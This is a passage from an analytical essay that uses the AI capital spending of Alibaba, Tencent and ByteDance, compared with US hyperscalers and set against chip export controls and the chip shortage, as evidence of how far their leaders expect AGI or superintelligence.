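A share sale is also ambiguous evidence of belief. It shows that Alibaba wants to build faster than its businesses can pay for. But issuing shares gives new investors part of all future profits, so someone who expected ASI to multiply those profits would rather borrow. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares had lost about 43% of their value in 2026 by its November results, according to *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (Ifeng 凤凰网, 2026), so this was not an obviously good year to sell them. Alibaba could also have chosen shares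 over borrowing because it was cautious about debt.

Alibaba's losses on research and consumer products are not clearly better evidence of belief in ASI than its spending on data centres. The division that combines its model laboratories, the Qwen app and its office assistant lost 10.5 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026, on revenue of 4.4 billion. That loss was larger than the 8.8 billion yuan the cloud and chip division earned. Rao reports that Alibaba attributes the loss to both investment in AI capabilities and the cost of answering the Qwen app's users. The second is an ordinary expense of competing for consumers, and the single figure for the division does not show how much Alibaba spent on research.

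### The case Wu makes to investors

Wu told investors in August 2026 that AI capex would pay for itself within three years at current average gross margins. The company had been less definite on its November 2025 call, when management said the payoff was hard to quantify, according to an automated summary by the stock-data site MarketBeat (2025).

Suppose a server costs 100 and brings in 33.3 a year after running costs, so it pays for itself in three years. If it lasts five years, the return is about 20% a year. If it lasts four, the return is about 13%, and if it lasts only three, it makes no profit. An ordinary business might seek returns of 13% to 20%, and they depend on customers continuing to pay for the next few years. The three-year payback period is more than three times the ten months that Liang Wenfeng described for DeepSeek, although Wu may be counting buildings and other costs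 that Liang left out.

Wu's longer-term target is more than $100 billion of external cloud revenue in 2030, at a profit margin of at least 20%. According to a text of the March 2026 call published by VectorShift, Alibaba described the goal as $100 billion of combined cloud and AI revenue within five years. It said on the same call that external cloud revenue had passed 100 billion yuan in the first eleven months of its financial year. At that pace, revenue for the full year would be about $16 billion, and reaching $100 billion five years later would require growth of about 45% a year. External revenue grew 64% in the September quarter of 2026.

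The target is therefore ambitious, but Alibaba can reach it if its current growth continues. Amazon's cloud business passed $100 billion in annual revenue in 2024, without ASI. The target is also less than 0.2% of what AGI would be worth by Wu's own account, since half of the world's GDP of more than $110 trillion is at least $55 trillion. Competition might leave Alibaba with a very small share of that even if AGI arrived, but the target is not evidence that Wu built AGI into the forecast, let alone ASI.

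He also expects the company's cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. Rao and Ifeng report that he said investment will be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, but Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports that he said on the same call that the heaviest period is already passing. If Rao and Ifeng are right, Alibaba has at least seven more quarters of heavy spending ahead. At the average outflow of the last two quarters, seven such quarters would use about 277 billion yuan, more than half of the 488 billion in cash and liquid investments it held at the end of September.

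Losing that much would hurt Alibaba, so the spending is good evidence that its leaders expect strong demand for AI. It is weak evidence about whether they expect ASI. Alibaba's AI-related revenue had more than doubled from a year earlier for thirteen quarters in a row, and Rao lists carmakers, banks, robotics firms and biotechnology companies among the customers buying more. A cloud company with demand growing like this would probably build quickly even if its leaders did not expect ASI. Wu's case to investors would depend on ASI only if he were asking them to accept losses that ordinary demand could not recover, and he promises them the opposite.

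### The 20-gigawatt target

On 22 September 2026 Alibaba announced that its data centres worldwide would be able to draw more than 20 gigawatts of electrical power by 2032 (Zhang Jie 2026, *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032*). On the 19 November earnings call, Wu said the company might lower that target and reduce capex somewhat, according to TMTPost's (钛媒体) *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*.

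He blamed changes in government policy towards computing power. On 16 November the US Commerce Department had published a rule on data centres anywhere in the world that might supply computing power to companies in China and other restricted countries. Ifeng reports that these data centres will need a licence to obtain advanced AI chips and servers, and that those already providing such services have 90 days to get one. Wu now expects cloud revenue to grow 30–45% in the next financial year, and growth to return to 50% or more in 2028. He said that customers still wanted more computing power than the industry could supply.

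This rule would force a company to reconsider its overseas data centres whether or not it believed in ASI, so a cut would be almost no evidence about Wu's beliefs. The episode is better evidence of how much weight the original target deserved, because Alibaba gave up nothing by announcing a goal for 2032 and could start to retreat from it within two months.

Wu's plans for the chips Alibaba makes itself are better evidence. Its chip subsidiary, T-Head, will probably supply the vast majority of its new AI chips after 2027. Yicai Global reports that T-Head's flagship chips will go first to improving models at Alibaba and its closest partners. While computing power is scarce, Alibaba could rent those chips to customers instead, so it is giving up some immediate revenue to develop better models. Like the machines DeepSeek reserves for training, though, this is only moderate evidence of a belief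 in superintelligence.

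## Why do Chinese companies spend so much less than US hyperscalers?

Alibaba's capex is large relative to its cash flow but small compared with Amazon's or Alphabet's capex. If US companies spend so much because they expect AGI, the gap could mean that Chinese companies expect it less. Chan gave the House committee this kind of comparison.

The table gives capex in billions of dollars, converted at 6.67 yuan to the dollar, the rate Yicai Global used in November 2026. Alibaba's and Tencent's figures cover nine months of each year and come from company accounts, including Tencent's November 2026 results announcement. ByteDance is private, so its figures are press estimates. For 2025, SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025) gives about 150 billion yuan. For 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported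 a plan of more than 200 billion yuan. Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported a much higher figure.

The US plans for 2026 come from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Amazon's spending and Alphabet's forecast for 2025 come from Quartz. Meta's 2025 figure is calculated from Shopifreaks' *Amazon, Google, Meta, & Microsoft plan to go wild on capex* (2026), which describes $135 billion as an 87% rise. Microsoft's is what remains of the $359 billion total in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) after subtracting the other three, and it probably covers the fiscal year to June 2025. Baidu is left out because no comparable figure was available.

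| Company | 2025, $ billion | 2026, $ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 14.9 (April–December) | about 22 (January–September) | Company accounts |
| Tencent | 8.9 (January–September) | 24.9 (January–September) | Company accounts |
| ByteDance | about 22 | 30 to 70 | Press estimates |
| Amazon | about 130 | about 220 | Press report; company plan |
| Alphabet | 91 to 93 | up to 205 | Company forecasts |
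| Microsoft | about 65 | about 170 | Subtraction; company plan |
| Meta | about 72 | up to 145 | Calculated from a press report; company plan |

### How large the gap is

Alibaba's 380 billion yuan pledge comes to about $18 billion a year at the exchange rate of early 2025. The four US plans for 2026 add up to $740 billion, about forty times as much. But this compares one company with four, and Alibaba is spending faster than it pledged.

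Actual spending gives a smaller ratio. In the September quarter of 2026, Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan and Tencent paid out 65.1 billion, together about $17 billion. The US plans average $185 billion a quarter, roughly eleven times as much. Using Tencent's reported capex of 81.4 billion yuan instead of its cash payments lowers the ratio to about nine. Per company, the US hyperscalers spend around five times as much. The true gap that quarter was probably somewhat wider, because US spending has risen through the year. Goldman (2026) put the four US companies' first-quarter total at just over $130 billion, so they would have to average about $200 billion in the other three quarters to meet their plans.

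Much of the gap exists because the Chinese companies are smaller. Alibaba's capex was 19% of its revenue in the September quarter and 25% in the quarter before. Tencent's was 39% and 26% in the same two quarters. The four US companies had revenue of roughly $1.6 trillion in 2025. If that grows by 15% in 2026, their planned capex will be about 40% of that year's revenue. Alphabet's latest quarter fits this estimate. Its capex was $51.4 billion, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site. Alphabet (2025) reported revenue of $102.3 billion for the same quarter a year earlier, so if revenue grew by 15%, capex was about 44% of it.

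Alibaba and Tencent together spent 24% to 28% of their revenue that quarter, depending on the Tencent figure used. As a share of revenue, the gap shrinks from nine to eleven times to about 1.5 to 1.7 times. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, called its recent payments abnormally high, so a typical quarter might show a wider gap. Over the first nine months of 2026, Tencent's capex was 27% of its revenue.

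Some Chinese companies are also straining their finances as much as some US ones. Tencent's free cash flow in the September quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan (about minus $10.4 billion), slightly worse than Alphabet's minus $9.1 billion. It would have been positive without Tencent's large advance payments for computing power.

### Money and customers

The largest Chinese companies do not seem to lack money. ByteDance earned about $50 billion in profit in 2025. It then asked banks for a $20 billion loan and received offers of more than $30 billion, as Ding (丁, 2026) reports in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*. It raised the loan to $29.6 billion, at one of the lowest interest rates any Chinese technology company has paid on such a loan.

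Chinese companies have less cloud business. Alibaba's cloud division took in 61 billion yuan, or about $9.1 billion, in the September quarter of 2026, while Google Cloud took in $15.2 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Alibaba's AI products bring in about $11 billion a year at their latest quarterly rate. Microsoft's AI revenue had passed $37 billion a year by the spring, according to *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan, 2026). Google Cloud's customers had also signed contracts for more than $460 billion of future services, over twice Alphabet's planned capex for the year. Such orders give US companies a reason to spend even if they don't believe in AGI, so their spending is weaker evidence of that belief than its size suggests.

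The chip shortage is partly why cloud revenue is low, though. Tencent says its cloud revenue grew faster, at 35%, partly because it devoted more computing power to renting out graphics chips and selling access to models. This suggests that customers already wanted more computing power than Tencent had been selling.

### How far chips limit spending

US export controls keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, so Chinese companies have fewer chips to buy. In the leaked transcript of the May 2026 investor meeting, Liang Wenfeng said it would be an outstanding result if DeepSeek's buyers managed to spend 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) in a year. At that rate, the 50 billion yuan from DeepSeek's first funding round would last two and a half years. If the transcript is accurate, DeepSeek could not spend its money as fast as it wanted to.

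Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that chip restrictions were a hurdle for every Chinese company, whether it built data centres abroad or rented them. He says in Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* that training will suffer and that Tencent's next model may take longer. But Mitchell had seen no harm to the cloud business, because Chinese chips can already run finished models efficiently. The shortage therefore seems to affect training most, and training is the spending most closely tied to AGI, so a company's accounts might not show that it wants to train far larger models.

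US companies are short of capacity too. S&P Global (2026) reports that Alphabet is renting expensive capacity from other cloud companies because it cannot build enough of its own. Alphabet still bought more than $50 billion of equipment and buildings in one quarter, so a shortage can limit one company's spending at a far higher level than another's.

The Chinese government limits some of this spending. The US government had approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but by May 2026 the Chinese government had not allowed companies to import it. Feng also reports that ByteDance was giving Chinese chips a larger share of its budget, partly because the government wanted it to. This government influence is almost no evidence of what ByteDance's leaders believe, and it is ambiguous evidence of the government's own priorities. Officials who expected AGI within a few years might allow in every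 chip they could get, or they might refuse to depend on a supplier that the US government could cut off.

The US rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies took effect on 19 November 2026, too late to explain any of the spending in the table, though it could widen the gap from now on. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered buyers.

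Still, chip supply does not set a fixed limit on their spending. Tencent's quarterly capex rose from 13 billion yuan to 81.4 billion in a year. ByteDance first planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026, and five months later it was discussing the equivalent of about 467 billion. Higher prices explain some of the increase, since one of Feng's sources attributed part of an earlier rise to more expensive memory chips, but they can hardly explain most of it. These companies evidently could buy much more equipment when they decided to, so some of their low spending in 2025 may have been a choice. A company can choose to spend less because it doubts AGI, or because it has not yet found a product that people will pay for.

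### Rented, idle and more efficient computers

Capex also leaves out some of the computing power that Chinese companies use, because a company that rents servers usually records the rent as an operating cost. Zhidongxi's (智东西) *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) calculates that Tencent made 86 billion yuan of advance payments for computing power in the September quarter. That is 21 billion yuan more than all its capex payments, so at least that much probably went on something other than capex, such as rented machines.

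Nobody has published a good estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said its November rule was meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computers remotely (BIS, 2026). But it did not say how much they were renting, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out. Including rented capacity would narrow the gap by an unknown amount, though the comparison would also have to include Alphabet's rented capacity.

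ByteDance is also expanding abroad, with a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. Any foreign data centres it owns would count as capex. The Thai project now needs US licences for any advanced American chips.

Idle data centres in China are a poor explanation for low spending in 2026, because Alibaba and DeepSeek were both short of computing power by November that year. Computing power can sit idle in one place while companies elsewhere are short of it. The small, scattered clusters that ChinaTalk's sceptic described, for example, would be of little use for training a large model. Idle capacity may have held back spending earlier, since it would be a reason to stop building, and Joe Tsai's warning about data centres without customers shows that an Alibaba leader took the risk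 seriously.

More efficient engineering lets a company serve the same users with fewer machines. Tencent is testing an AI assistant, Xiaowei, inside its messaging app WeChat. Its managers expect that offering it to all 1.4 billion users would cost less per quarter than their chatbot Yuanbao did early in 2026, as Zheng (郑, 2026) reports in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*. But efficiency also makes each chip more profitable, which gives a company with customers waiting a reason to buy more. Lau says that computing efficiency is doubling every year, but Tencent still plans to keep capex near its peak through 2027.

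### Tencent spends like Alibaba without forecasting superintelligence

Tencent helps test whether belief in AGI drives this spending. It spent more than Alibaba in the September quarter of 2026, despite having less revenue, but its leaders justified the spending very differently. In Zheng's account of the November earnings call, Lau and Mitchell talk about products, equipment prices and when profits will recover, and give no forecast of AGI or ASI.

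Lau said the new infrastructure was mainly for launching products built around AI. One of them, the work assistant WorkBuddy, had annualized revenue of more than $500 million, and its quarterly revenue was more than five times that of the previous quarter. Managers also thought Xiaowei might add 10% or 20% to WeChat's revenue, which is several hundred billion yuan a year. Fulfilling these hopes would require only a better version of today's AI.

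Tencent is also as willing as Alibaba to lose money on AI. Its new AI products reduced its operating profit by about 15.2 billion yuan in the quarter, while Alibaba's model laboratories and apps lost 10.5 billion. The two companies measure these losses differently.

Fear of losing to competitors may also drive Tencent's spending. In an article published two days before its results, Tencent called the AI revolution a matter of survival and said companies that failed to invest would be overthrown. Tencent's chat app has 1.4 billion users, so the company has a lot to lose if people start using a competitor's AI assistant to shop, work and send messages.

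The comparison shows that a Chinese company can spend at Alibaba's level, and explain the spending to investors, without Wu's forecast of superintelligence. Tencent's leaders may still privately expect AGI and see no advantage in telling shareholders.

### How companies respond when chips arrive

A chip shortage can hide differences in what companies believe about AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company convinced AGI is near would spend 200 billion yuan a year on chips, and a more doubtful company would spend 120 billion. If each can find only 100 billion yuan worth of chips, both spend 100 billion, and an observer can't tell from their spending which company is convinced. If each can then find 150 billion yuan worth, the convinced company spends 150 billion and the doubtful one spends 120 billion.

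Real companies are harder to tell apart, because one with many customers will also keep buying chips. How a company uses its new chips is more informative than how many it buys. If it rents them out, it is serving customers it already has. If it uses them for training while customers are waiting, it is giving up income now for a better model later.

Alibaba will probably face this choice in 2027. According to Wang, its next AI chip, the Zhenwu V900, is due to enter mass production in the first quarter and will have three times the computing performance of the current one. Wu expects Alibaba's own chips to be fully able to train very large models by then. When he promised to put model development first, the new chips did not yet exist in quantity.

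At Tencent, Mitchell expects spending to fall after 2027, and Lau expects equipment to be much cheaper in 2028 and Chinese suppliers to catch up in the long run. Lower prices would let Tencent spend less and still add as much computing power. But a company convinced that more computing power would soon produce AGI would probably keep its budget and buy more chips. The plan to spend less is mild evidence that Tencent's leaders do not believe this. However, they can change the plan, and they were speaking to shareholders who had just seen a large cash outflow.

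ByteDance may be an exception. Ding cites reports that it could invest $100 billion in AI in 2027 if economic and business conditions remain good. That would be close to what Meta, which also makes most of its money from advertising, plans to spend in 2026. The condition is some evidence that ByteDance doesn't expect AGI to transform the economy within a few years, since a company that did would have less reason to cut its budget in an ordinary downturn.
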